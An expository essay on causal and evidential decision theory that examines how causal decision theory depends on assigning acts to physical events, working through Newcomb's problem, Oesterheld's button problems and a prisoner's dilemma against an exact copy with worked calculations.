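# Causal decision theory and the question of which physical events are the agent's own acts

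## What causal decision theory must be told about the agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies a number for how much it wants each possible outcome by that outcome's probability if the agent takes the option, then adds up the products. It chooses the option with the highest total. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about how to read "if the agent takes the option". Evidential decision theorists use the outcome's probability given that the agent performs the act, while causal decision theorists use the probability the outcome would have if the agent performed the act, counting only what the act would change.

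Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) agree about most choices. Both recommend studying for an exam, for example, because studying is a sign that a student will pass and also helps to cause it. They disagree when an act is a sign of something that it does nothing to bring about. They may also differ in how much one has to know about the agent before applying them. CDT counts only the effects of the agent's acts, so anyone who applies it has to say which events in the world are those acts. This is obvious for a person sitting at a table. It is much less obvious if an exact copy of the person sits at another table, or if the agent has to find itself in a physical description of the world where nothing is labeled "me".

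### One sum, two sets of weights

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both theories over the same small model. It has three variables: a hidden state *s*, which the agent cannot see; the act *a*; and the outcome *e*. Arrows show causal influence. One runs from the hidden state to the act, one from the hidden state to the outcome, and one from the act to the outcome. The probability of any combination of the three is then a product with one factor per variable:

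P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The value of an act according to EDT is

Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

and its value according to CDT is

Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

Here u(e) is the utility of the outcome. The evidential and causal calculations differ only in the last factor. An evidential agent weights each hidden state by P(s | a), its probability given the act, while a causal agent uses P(s), its probability before taking the act into account.

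The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. His do-operator sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts the arrows that lead into it. This removes the factor P(a | s) from the product above and leaves the other two. The rationale is that when someone intervenes to set a variable, its ordinary causes no longer explain its value, so the value carries no information about them.

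Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, drives the two values apart. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already guessed which it will be, and has put the million in the opaque box only if she expected one-boxing. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs:

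| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates the evidential expected values for an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is right. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

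For the causal sum, let the hidden state be the condition of the agent's brain when the predictor examined it, together with what the predictor then put in the box. Suppose that before deliberating the agent thought a full box and an empty one equally likely. Its choice does not change that probability, because nothing it does now can affect the prediction. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Two-boxing would come out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever the starting probability, because it pays $1,000 more in both columns of the table.

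Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. One-boxers argue that only money is at stake, and that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the richer people were offered better boxes. Business-class passengers are also richer than other passengers, but buying the ticket didn't make them rich. Two-boxers add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both whatever it contained, so the agent already knows what the advice would be. An evidential agent would pay $100,000 to stop the predictor from revealing the contents before the choice, because it expects that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and knows that people who take both usually get only a thousand. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured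 two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

### Someone has to name the act

Pearl's operation works on any variable in a graph. The causal sum above set *a*, but we could also set *s*. Suppose the graph and numbers stay the same, with a predictor who is right 95% of the time, but someone mistakenly lists the filling of the opaque box as the agent's act. Setting the box to "full" is then worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1,001,000 = 1,000,050, and setting it to "empty" is worth 950, so CDT recommends filling the box.

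Any causal decision theorist would rightly reject that reading, because the agent at the table did not fill the box. But we know this from the story, not from the arrows and probabilities, which are the same whichever variable we pick as the act.

The causal sum has two inputs that the evidential sum lacks. The first is a causal graph. Everitt and colleagues stress that the do-operator has a meaning only for a probability distribution that comes with one. The second is the choice of a node in that graph to operate on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has proposed rivals to CDT, complains that many academic treatments take the whole distribution over "what would happen if" as given. In *Causal decision theories*, he summarizes the theory roughly as imagining the universe as it will be when you physically act, changing only your physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. This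 procedure requires the second input, because you must first identify which part of the universe is your act.

Older versions of CDT do without Pearl's graphs and take in the same information elsewhere. David Lewis built his version on what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one spells out in full detail which of the agent's concerns its present acts can causally affect, in what way, and which concerns they leave untouched. An option A gets the value

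Σ P(K) · U(K & A)

with the sum running over the dependency hypotheses K. In Newcomb's problem two of them matter. According to one, taking the opaque box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000; according to the other, the yields are nothing and $1,000. An agent can be as unsure as it likes about which one is true. What it cannot do is state either of them without already knowing what its present acts are, since the definition contains those very words. The paper *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, which adopts Lewis's hypotheses, also lists the available acts as a separate ingredient of every decision problem, alongside the agent's credences, its utilities and the possible outcomes. The acts thus go in twice.

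Brian Skyrms's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, also takes the act as given, because it starts by sorting all relevant factors into those the agent's act may influence and those it may not. The earliest version, which Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis in 1972, takes the act as given too. It uses the probability of conditionals such as "if the agent were to take one box, there would be a million in it".

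EDT also needs a list of the agent's options, as much as causal decision theory does. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that an expected utility can be computed for any proposition. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but it would be absurd to conclude that one ought to bring it about. EDT does not, however, need the causal graph. Lewis (2012), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 paper, grants that the evidential theory, which does not mention causal relations, is simple and conceptually economical.

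The two theories also respond differently when the modeller leaves one of the agent's acts off the list. A causal calculation keeps the omitted act's probability fixed unless that act is an effect of something on the list, while an evidential calculation changes the probability as long as the omitted act correlates with whatever the agent conditions on.

### Finding oneself in a physical description

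Much of decision theory and most work in artificial intelligence avoid this difficulty because their models include a boundary around the agent. Everitt and colleagues call such models dualistic. The agent influences the environment only through its actions, and the environment contains no other information about the agent. A chess program fits this description. The modeller supplies a probability distribution over the agent's next observation for each action, and calculating expected utility is then routine. Real agents, however, are part of the world they act on. Their choices have causes in that world, and other parts of it, such as a predictor's notes or a second machine running the same code, may carry information about those choices. Nobody has supplied the distribution for such an embedded agent, and EDT and CDT are two proposals for how to derive it.

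Rob Bensinger draws a similar line in a series of essays on how a reasoner could treat itself as part of nature. In Bensinger (2020), *Naturalized Induction*, a "Cartesian" reasoner assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment. His standard example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method of prediction. A reasoner that doesn't assume this boundary faces what he calls the problem of phenomenological bridges. Its evidence arrives in its own format, say a patch of red in a camera image, but its hypotheses about the world describe particles or voltages, not patches of red. To test such a hypothesis, the reasoner needs a further rule stating that it sees red when certain transistors are in a certain condition. Without the rule, the hypothesis predicts nothing about what the reasoner will see, so no observation can count for or against it. The rule is itself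 open to doubt, and a reasoner can often save a simple physics by adopting a complicated rule, or save a simple rule by adopting a complicated physics.

A rule of this kind, called a bridge principle, has two parts. The *observation bridge* locates the agent's observations in a world model, which the agent needs in order to learn which world is actual. The *act bridge* locates the agent's acts in the model, which the agent needs in order to work out what difference it can make.

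An agent that succeeds at the first job may still fail at the second. A robot might know exactly which camera supplies its image but not which of several identical arms its motor signals drive. Schwarz (*Newly published*) notes that the question of what an agent's options are parallels an older question in the theory of learning, about which propositions an agent should update on when it has an experience.

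Both EDT and CDT need observation bridges, since both start from beliefs that respond to evidence. The dispute is about act bridges. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld has claimed that CDT depends on these more heavily than EDT does.

Wei Dai and the economist Robin Hanson discussed which acts count as the agent's own in an exchange under the post *what program are you*. The discussion concerned newer theories that tell an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements. Hanson objected that this advice depends on what one takes that computation to be. An agent that regarded the laws of physics as its program would choose as if it controlled every physical object. Dai, who had proposed one of the newer theories, answered that CDT has the same gap. Dai's example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates (C) or defects (D). Each does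 better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dai asked why a player takes {C, D} as the options, when the player could identify with both participants and choose among the four pairs of moves.

The arithmetic of CDT does not rule out the longer list, in which each option is a pair of moves, one for each player. A selfish player choosing from that list would pick the pair in which it defects and the other player cooperates, because that pair gives it the highest payoff. This is obviously silly, since the other player's move is not its to make. CDT's calculation does not determine which moves belong to which player, so that judgement has to be supplied as an input.

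Hanson's side of the argument has some force. The objection was that if a theory of how agents should behave gives identity a central place, it should also explain how to settle identity. One comment in the thread questioned whether any decision theory is responsible for dividing up the world in the first place. Another proposed treating the agent's boundaries as an external input, like the probabilities and utilities that EDT takes and the causal relations that CDT takes as well, because the right division is intuitively obvious in most problems. This seems fair for people making everyday decisions. It helps less with an agent that has to work from a bare physical model, because such an agent lacks the intuition that was supposed to supply the input.

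All this suggests a thesis about CDT that particular cases can support or undermine. *CDT may be uncertain among assignments of acts to physical events, but every hypothesis it uses must contain one, and an event that no assignment includes cannot count as chosen.* In symbols, let each hypothesis *h* consist of a world, a causal graph for it, and a set of events A_h that the hypothesis identifies as the agent's act. The value of choosing *a* is then

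Σₕ P(h) · Σₑ P(e | do(A_h = a), h) · u(e)

The first sum allows any amount of doubt about where the agent is and what it controls, but every *h* must have an A_h, since the do-operator would otherwise have nothing to act on. If an event belongs to no A_h, CDT gives it the same probability under every option unless the agent's act affects it.

The thesis would fail if a causal agent could sometimes reach a sensible verdict without any assignment, or if EDT needed one just as much. An evidential agent conditions on a proposition like "I choose C", so it must have some view about which physical events go together with that proposition. It is unclear whether it can form that view without implicitly relying on an assignment.

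### Decision, bodily movement or brain event

Philosophers disagree about what exactly an agent sets when it chooses, even when the agent is a single human being. Lewis took an agent's options to be the most specific propositions that the agent can make true at will. In *What are our options?*, Schwarz objects that if I can raise my hand at will, then I can also make it true at will that I raise my hand and that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, given that he did cross it. The longer proposition is more specific, so by Lewis's definition simply raising my hand is not an option.

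Uncertainty about one's own abilities causes further trouble. In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz describes Bob, who suspects that a button in front of him turns on the light. It does, so he can turn on the light by pressing it. But if "turn on the light by pressing the button" were one of his options, his calculation would ignore the chance that the button does something else.

Hedden concludes that an agent's options are all and only the decisions that the agent is presently able to make. If the light comes on, or even if the arm moves, that is a consequence of the decision. He requires that the agent be able to take each option and believe that they can, and that the agent's options depend only on the agent's beliefs and desires.

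In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) argues that nobody could meet all of these demands. Any agent could have a duplicate in the same mental state who is about to be killed by a bus they haven't seen, and who will never complete another decision. The duplicate has no options, because they can't do anything. If options depended on mental states alone, the original agent would have none either. Koon infers that an agent's options depend partly on the outside world, and he sees no other reason to define them by mental states alone. He proposes that options are exhaustive combinations of elementary bodily movements.

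Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, objects to treating either movements or decisions as the agent's options. He argues that a description of an option should include nothing the agent is unsure of, but should be specific enough to distinguish all the things the agent could do. His example, from Richard Jeffrey, is a skilled marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind, in effect choosing among thousands of configurations of his joints. The marksman could not describe any of these configurations, and "I decide to shoot at the target" fits them all.

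Schwarz therefore proposes that the objects of choice are tags that describe nothing, physical or mental. The agent's probability function contains a tag X\* for every control state X, an inner state that beliefs and desires cause and that in turn drives behaviour. When deliberation settles on X\*, a reliable mechanism produces X. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow each tag. A robot might come to expect that after a given tag it will move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2, for instance when the floor is slippery or a glass wall blocks it.

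It makes no difference to Newcomb's problem which of these views is right, because the predictor finished her work before the decision, the brain event and the movement of the hand. Schwarz's proposal still matters to the thesis because it comes closest to describing an agent that starts with no act bridge and builds one by learning. Over a long run of Newcomb problems, such an agent would learn that the tag for one-boxing is reliably followed by its hand going to the opaque box and by that box turning out to be full. An evidential agent can use this record alone, but a causal agent must add that the control state caused the hand to move and did not cause the million to be in the box. It must get this from something other than these correlations, such as the order of the events.

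## Two button problems: which agents might be you

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld devised two small problems that bear directly on the thesis that CDT needs an assignment of acts to physical events. In both, "you" are an agent who has a full description of one or more possible worlds and must work out which of the agents described might be you.

### Five worlds and one observation

Oesterheld starts with an agent that considers five world models equally likely. The models could be cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state step by step under fixed rules. The agent then makes an observation. Worlds 1 and 2 contain no agents, and nobody in world 3 makes this observation. Worlds 4 and 5 each contain exactly one agent that makes it. The first three worlds therefore drop to probability 0, and the last two rise from 1/5 to 1/2 each.

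Suppose the agent can do either *a* or *b*. Each world has exactly one agent with the right observation, and that agent does *a* in world 4 and *b* in world 5. Doing *a* is therefore conclusive evidence that world 4 is the actual one. An evidential agent that would rather live in world 4 does *a* for this reason, even if *a* has no significant effects. A causal agent keeps the probability of each world at 1/2 and considers what *a* and *b* would change in each. If they would change nothing it cares about, it is indifferent between them.

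The probabilities are easy to calculate once someone has decided which worlds contain the observation. A world of rocks clearly doesn't, but nothing in a cellular automaton's grid marks a patch of cells as an observation. Suppose a pattern in world 3 reacts to its surroundings much as the agents in worlds 4 and 5 do, and a slightly broader observation bridge would count it as making the observation. Under that bridge, worlds 3, 4 and 5 would each get probability 1/3, even though the physics and the priors are unchanged.

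Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates the trade-off between a simple bridge and a simple physics with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees colours in groups of four. Cai takes itself to be the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, with each colour coming from one of its four neighbours. On one hypothesis, black tiles always look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta, and the grid obeys fairly complicated laws. The other hypothesis adds an exception to the colour rule, because grey tiles to the north look cyan. But its physics has only one law, which is that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they disagree about the present state of the grid and what Cai will see next.

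Bensinger doesn't think Cai can always tell which bridge is right. He warns that an agent whose bridges can be arbitrarily complicated could justify believing that the universe is a single apricot. He also argues against building one fixed bridge into a machine, since its designers aren't certain which bridge is correct. So an agent should treat its bridges as hypotheses and adjust their probabilities as evidence comes in. He counts act bridges among these hypotheses, meaning bridges that run from an experienced decision to the behaviour that follows it.

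A different question is how to assign probabilities when world 4 contains two agents with the right observation and world 5 contains only one. Halving keeps each world at 1/2, while thirding gives world 4 a probability of 2/3. Bensinger lists such questions separately from the problem of bridges, which seems right because one has to identify the agents before counting them.

### One Button Per Agent

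Two similar agents have the same utility function, and each is alone in a room with a button. If agent 1 presses her button, she creates 1 unit of utility. If agent 2 presses hers, she creates −50 units. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. Should you press?

The agents share a utility function, so it doesn't matter which of them enjoys or suffers the result. You care exactly as much about a button press in the other room as about one in yours.

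Let *q* be your credence that you are agent 2. CDT counts only what your own press would bring about, which is +1 if you are agent 1 and −50 if you are agent 2. Compared with not pressing, the value of pressing is

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−50) = 1 − 51q

so CDT presses only if *q* is below 1/51, or just under 2%.

How high should *q* be? Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that a villain who learns that someone has duplicated him should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. If agent 2 is your duplicate in this sense, *q* is 1/2 and CDT values pressing at −24.5. Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty, by treating unknown odds as if they were known to be even, and that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. Much of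 this makes no difference here, since CDT gives the same advice for any *q* above 1/51 (about 2%). The objection would be a problem for CDT only if it left *q* without a definite value, or with a range of values reaching below 1/51.

But Oesterheld's agents are only similar, and Elga's conclusion about duplicates doesn't settle how similar agents must be for it to apply. Suppose you assign probability *s* to agent 2 counting as an instance of you, and if she does, you are equally likely to be either agent. Then *q* is s/2, and CDT recommends pressing only if *s* is below 2/51, about 4%. So a causal agent presses the button if it is 97% sure that agent 2 is somebody else, but not if it is 95% sure.

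EDT needs a further number. Let *r* be the amount by which your pressing raises the probability that the other agent presses. If you are agent 1, your press comes with its own +1 and with an extra chance *r* of −50 from next door. If you are agent 2, it comes with −50 and an extra chance *r* of +1. The value of pressing is therefore

(1 − q)(1 − 50r) + q(r − 50) = 1 − 50r − 51q(1 − r)

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, the last term is never positive. The total is therefore at most 1 − 50*r*, which is negative when *r* exceeds 1/50. In that case, EDT recommends against pressing the button for every value of *q*.

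| Value of pressing | Surely agent 1 (q = 0) | Equally likely to be either (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, whatever r is | +1 | −24.5 |
| EDT, r = 0 | +1 | −24.5 |
| EDT, r = 0.1 | −4 | −26.95 |
| EDT, r = 1 | −49 | −49 |

A correlation of 1/50 is very weak. If agent 2 makes the same choice as you with probability *p*, whichever choice you make, then *r* is 2*p* − 1, so a match rate of just over 51% is enough. Lewis (1979) similarly observed that the dispute between the two conceptions of rationality in Newcomb's problem arises even when the agent thinks the prediction quite unreliable.

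Describing the buttons without saying whose they are shows more clearly why the bridge matters so much more to CDT. Let *x* be the amount by which your choosing to press raises the probability that button 1 goes down, and *y* the same for button 2. EDT's value for pressing is x − 50y, which can be calculated without deciding which press is yours. CDT's value requires splitting *y* into two parts. The first, *q*, is the probability that you are the one at button 2, and CDT counts it. The second, (1 − q)r, reflects what your choice indicates about somebody else, and CDT ignores it. When the correlation is perfect, *x* and *y* both equal 1 whatever *q* is, so *q* can't be worked out from them. EDT's value is then always −49, while CDT's ranges from +1 for an agent sure of being agent 1 to −50 for an agent sure of being agent 2.

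Oesterheld concludes that, in general, a CDT agent has no control through correlation, so it has to believe that it might be X if it wants to control what X does. Oddly, a CDT agent in his problem that cares a great deal about what happens in room 2 can take account of the link between its decision and that room only if it suspects that it is in there.

One might reply that the restriction is arbitrary. Leslie (1991) imagines having an exact double in the other half of the universe, who throws a stone if he does. He says he "quasi-causes" the double's throw. He grants that this isn't true causation but thinks it just as good for getting things done, so if he wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw a stone suitably over here. A causal decision theorist can accept every fact in this story and still deny that the distant bird's death is a consequence of Leslie's act. The two sides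 disagree about whether an outcome that reliably accompanies an act should count in its favour, which is also the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld notes that One Button Per Agent is essentially Newcomb's problem for an agent who may be a simulation inside the predictor.

### One Button Per World

EDT cannot ignore bridges. Oesterheld's other problem has two possible worlds, only one of which is actual. We can assume they are equally likely at the start. Each contains a single agent in a room with a button, and the two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in world 1 and −50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you.

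If the agent in world 2 also qualifies, your observations fit both worlds equally well, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. Pressing is then worth ½ · 1 + ½ · (−50) = −24.5 according to both theories. If she doesn't qualify, world 2 contains nobody with your observations, so you can rule it out, as the agent in the earlier example ruled out worlds 1 to 3. Pressing is then worth +1 according to both theories.

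A strong correlation between the agents doesn't help EDT here. Once you have ruled out world 2, it makes no difference what its inhabitant would have done, because she doesn't exist. Doubt about the bridge also affects both theories equally. If the agent in world 2 qualifies with probability *s*, world 2 ends up with probability s/(1 + s), and pressing is worth (1 − 50s)/(1 + s). Under both theories, you should press only if *s* is below 1/50.

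The figure of −24.5 for EDT assumes that pressing is no evidence about which world is actual. If the agent in world 1 were more than fifty times as likely to press as the agent in world 2, an evidential agent would press, because pressing would be strong enough evidence of being in world 1. CDT's figure would still be −24.5. But to apply either theory, we would first have to decide whether the inhabitant of world 2 might be you.

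CDT needs an act bridge as well. One Button Per Agent partly hides this, because whoever sees the walls of room 2 also has her finger on the button in room 2. Suppose instead that there is no second agent. The sign on your wall reads "room 1" and you trust it completely, but you think there is a probability *c* that a wiring fault connects your button to the mechanism in the other room. You know exactly where your observations occur, but CDT cannot assign a value to pressing without probabilities for what your press would set off. With those probabilities, the value is 1 − 51c. EDT gives the same value, but it can be calculated from how often each mechanism fires when you choose to press, without assuming that your choice causes the firing.

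Oesterheld has also sketched a variant of EDT that does not need the observation bridge, because the agent pretends to exist in every world as an extra, non-physical onlooker. This pretence would be useless to CDT, since a causal agent that identified with an onlooker with no physical effects would be indifferent among all its options.

### Where the correlation comes from

The asymmetry depends on *r*, and an agent may have no idea what *r* is. This alone is not a serious difficulty, because for a fixed *q* the value EDT assigns to pressing is linear in *r*, so only the average of *r* matters. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, uses the same quantity and considers agents who think it equally likely to be 1 or 0. Such an agent, if sure of being agent 1, values pressing at 1 − 25 = −24 and does not press. If it could learn *r* before choosing, it would press only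 when *r* was 0, so it should pay up to half a unit for the information. This fits Finnveden's conclusion that evidential agents will buy sufficiently cheap evidence about whether they influence each other enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A causal agent sure of being agent 1 would pay nothing, because *r* does not appear in its calculation.

It also doesn't matter if the influence is lopsided. Finnveden describes agents in a circle who, before choosing, usually learn what the neighbour on one side did. Each then has little evidential influence over that neighbour but a good deal over the other. In the button problem, only agent 1's influence over agent 2 can change EDT's verdict. If you are agent 2, pressing is worth −49 at best.

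A more serious worry is that *r* may already contain a bridge. An agent that thinks its press raises the probability of a press next door usually thinks so because it believes the person next door is like itself. Finnveden makes this explicit by assuming that agents' decisions correlate only because the agents believe they might be following similar algorithms, and cautions that the results probably would not hold for a prior with unjustified correlations.

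We can see what a strict version of this assumption does to the button problem. Suppose that with probability *s* agent 2 runs the same algorithm as you. In that case her choice always matches yours and you can't tell which of the two you are. Otherwise her choice has nothing to do with yours and you are certainly agent 1. Pressing then has the values

CDT: (1 − s) · 1 + s · (−24.5) = 1 − 25.5s

EDT: (1 − s) · 1 + s · (−49) = 1 − 50s

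Under EDT, you stop pressing when *s* exceeds 2%, and under CDT, you stop when it exceeds 3.9%. The two theories disagree only when *s* is between those figures. The same judgement about whether agent 2 is like you determines both verdicts, so EDT does not avoid the problem on this way of filling in the story.

Telling the agents where they are does not bring the disagreement back. Suppose each can read her room number and knows what both buttons do. Agent 1 now has a *q* of 0. But agent 2 knows that her button creates −50, so under both theories she should not press it. If agent 1 can count on her not to press, *r* is also 0, and under both theories agent 1 should press. CDT and EDT disagree widely only if agent 2 is a good guide to your choice and is someone, or something, that you are sure you are not.

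Such cases exist. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis points out that a replica of one's decision need not resemble oneself. It might be a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper, and match the original only through some complicated translation. Oesterheld makes a related point with two standard sorting algorithms, merge sort and insertion sort. They give the same output for every input, but work so differently that one would hesitate to say that a mind running one might, for all it knew, be running the other.

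Suppose agent 2 is a machine that reaches the same decisions as you by a different method. An engineer has fed it the description of room 1 and wired its output to the button in room 2. You are sure that you are not this machine, so *q* is 0, while *r* is close to 1. CDT recommends pressing the button, and EDT recommends not pressing it. Now suppose a colleague persuades you that any process with your outputs counts as an instance of you, and that you are as likely to be the machine as not. CDT now recommends not pressing, though nothing in either room has changed. If Oesterheld is right to doubt that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, it may be impossible to say whether the colleague is right.

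You don't have to settle that question to use EDT. You do need some reason to expect the machine to match you, such as a record of a hundred earlier problems in which it gave the same answers as you. To use the record, you must assume that today's choice is like those hundred. That judgement about yourself could be mistaken, but you would need it to forecast any of your own behaviour, and you can make it without supposing that you might be the machine.

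## The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The machine in room 2 matched your decisions although it worked differently from you. Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you and that the two of you face a prisoner's dilemma. You sit in separate rooms that look the same, and you can't communicate. The payoffs are as follows, with yours first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
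|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The usual argument for defecting does not depend on who the other player is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a version in which Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other would like, and each can keep it or hand it over. Since two caps are better than one and any cap is better than none, Bill should keep his whatever Rose does. The same reasoning applies to a game against a copy, unless the copy's move is part of the player's own act.

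### Three ways to assign the moves

Suppose your act is only the move your own hand makes. Let *p* be your credence that the copy cooperates. CDT holds *p* fixed, so cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2. Defecting is better by 2 for every value of *p*. This holds even if you don't know which twin you are, as long as you care about your own payoff, because defecting gains you 2 in either case.

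Suppose instead that both moves are one act. In the general formula, A_h now contains the movements of both hands, and the do-operator sets them to the same value. Joint cooperation yields 3 and joint defection yields 2, so CDT recommends cooperating. Dai's list has four pairs of moves, but here a single choice settles both moves, so the mixed pairs are not options.

There is also a case in which each twin makes only one move, neither knows which twin she is, and both care about the same twin's payoff. Say that both want twin 1 to do well. If you are twin 1, cooperating costs twin 1 2 units. If you are twin 2, cooperating brings twin 1 an extra 3 units, because her payoff goes from 0 to 3 if she cooperates and from 2 to 5 if she defects. Let *q* be your credence that you are twin 2. Compared with defecting, cooperating is worth

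3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2

so CDT recommends cooperating if *q* exceeds 2/5. A twin who thinks she is equally likely to be either one should therefore cooperate.

| Assignment of acts | CDT: cooperating minus defecting | EDT: cooperating minus defecting |
|---|---|---|
| One move is mine, and I care about my own payoff | −2 | +1 |
| Both moves are one act | +1 | +1 |
| One move is mine, I don't know which, and both twins care about twin 1 | 5q − 2 | +1 |

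The EDT column never changes. If you cooperate, you can be sure that the copy does too, and each of you gets 3. If you defect, each of you gets 2. You don't have to know which twin you are or even which twin you care about, since both receive the same amount in either outcome. What you do need is the belief that the other player is an exact copy in the same situation. (If the twins are only partly alike, EDT's verdict depends on how closely their choices match.)

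### Not knowing where you act, and acting in two places

CDT recommends cooperating to an agent that makes both moves at once. It also recommends cooperating to an agent that makes one move, thinks it equally likely to be either twin, and cares only about twin 1. The calculations are different, though. The first agent adds the two moves' effects on twin 1, which gives −2 + 3 = 1. The second averages them, which gives ½ · (−2) + ½ · 3 = ½.

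A sum and an equally weighted average always have the same sign, so the two agents agree as long as the odds are even. If a scratch on the wall raises your credence that you are twin 1 to 70%, then *q* is 0.3 and cooperating is worth −0.5, so under CDT you should now defect. The scratch would make no difference to an agent that acted in both rooms, because that agent would have no odds to revise.

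The agents can also disagree when the effect of one move depends on the other. Suppose that a door opens only if both twins push, that opening it is worth 10 to twin 1, and that a lone push costs her 1. An agent whose act consists of both pushes compares 10 with 0, so it pushes. An agent that makes only one of the pushes and has credence *p* that the other twin will push values pushing at

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

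and stays still if *p* is below 1/11. If both twins expect the other to stay still, both will stay still, and both will have been right. Not knowing which push is theirs doesn't help them, because the calculation is the same in either room.

In the general formula, an agent who is uncertain about her location divides her probability among several hypotheses, each with one move in A_h. If she controls both moves, a single hypothesis has two moves in its A_h. A causal agent may also be unsure which of these descriptions is correct. Suppose a selfish twin has credence *j* that both moves are her act and 1 − *j* that only one is. Cooperating is then worth j · 1 + (1 − j) · (−2) = 3j − 2 more to her than defecting, so she should cooperate if *j* exceeds 2/3. The formula handles this uncertainty easily, but it is much harder to say what evidence could raise or lower *j*.

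### One function or two

A 2012 LessWrong discussion, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, expresses the problem as code. The world is a program, U(), that takes no input, calls the agent, Self(), and returns the agent's utility. The opening post considers agents built from modules. One module tries to run pieces of code for a limited number of steps, and another searches for proofs that two pieces of code return the same result. The post defines a causal agent as one with the first module but not the second.

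Such an agent can't find out what it will do by simulating itself, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. It therefore substitutes an unknown variable for every function it can't finish running. It treats the variable for Self() as its choice, assigns probabilities to the others, and picks the value of Self() with the highest expected utility.

A participant asked what this agent would do in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where the world program calls the agent twice. Would it pick one of the calls at random and regard that one as "myself"? The answer was that it depends on how the programmer writes the calls. Let payoff(x, y) be what a player gets for making move x against move y. If the program is

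U() = payoff(Self(), Self())

then both calls are the same variable. The agent compares payoff(C, C) = 3 with payoff(D, D) = 2 and cooperates. To represent the ordinary dilemma, the programmer has to give the copy a different name:

U() = payoff(Self(), Twin())

Twin() contains the same code as Self(), but the agent treats it as a separate unknown and defects no matter what probabilities it assigns. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent can't simulate an exact copy of itself any more than it can simulate itself.

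The agent in the first program has joint control over the two calls to Self() in Newcomb's problem, because it sets the output of both. One reply in the thread describes this as "anthropic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about which instance one is. That label seems wrong because the agent isn't guessing which call it is.

The two programs differ only in a name and return the same number whatever code the agent runs. Suppose a programmer tidies up the second program by deleting the duplicate function and calling Self() instead. This turns a defector into a cooperator, although the program behaves exactly as before. The name supplied by the programmer therefore serves as an act bridge.

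### What the physical facts can settle

A physical description of the twins doesn't label the function their atoms compute, so if it can settle whether their choices are one act or two, it must do so in another way. One possible test is to intervene and see what changes. If one controller moves two robot arms by radio, changing its output changes how both arms move, and any causal decision theorist would count both movements as effects of one act. Now suppose each arm has its own controller, and a cable that kept the two controllers in step has been cut. The arms still move in unison because the controllers are identical and receive the same inputs, but jolting one controller changes only its own arm's movement. This is a physical difference between the two setups, and the twins resemble the separated controllers.

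MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe the same choice for twins who share source code. Intervening on your policy could mean changing the physical result of compiling that code on your machine, which leaves your twin's behaviour the same, or changing how the code compiles in every case, which changes your twin's behaviour too. They call the second kind of dependence logical causation and associate it with functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure. Pearl's notion of causation is the physical one. With the physical graph, CDT defects even if it evaluates whole policies instead of single acts.

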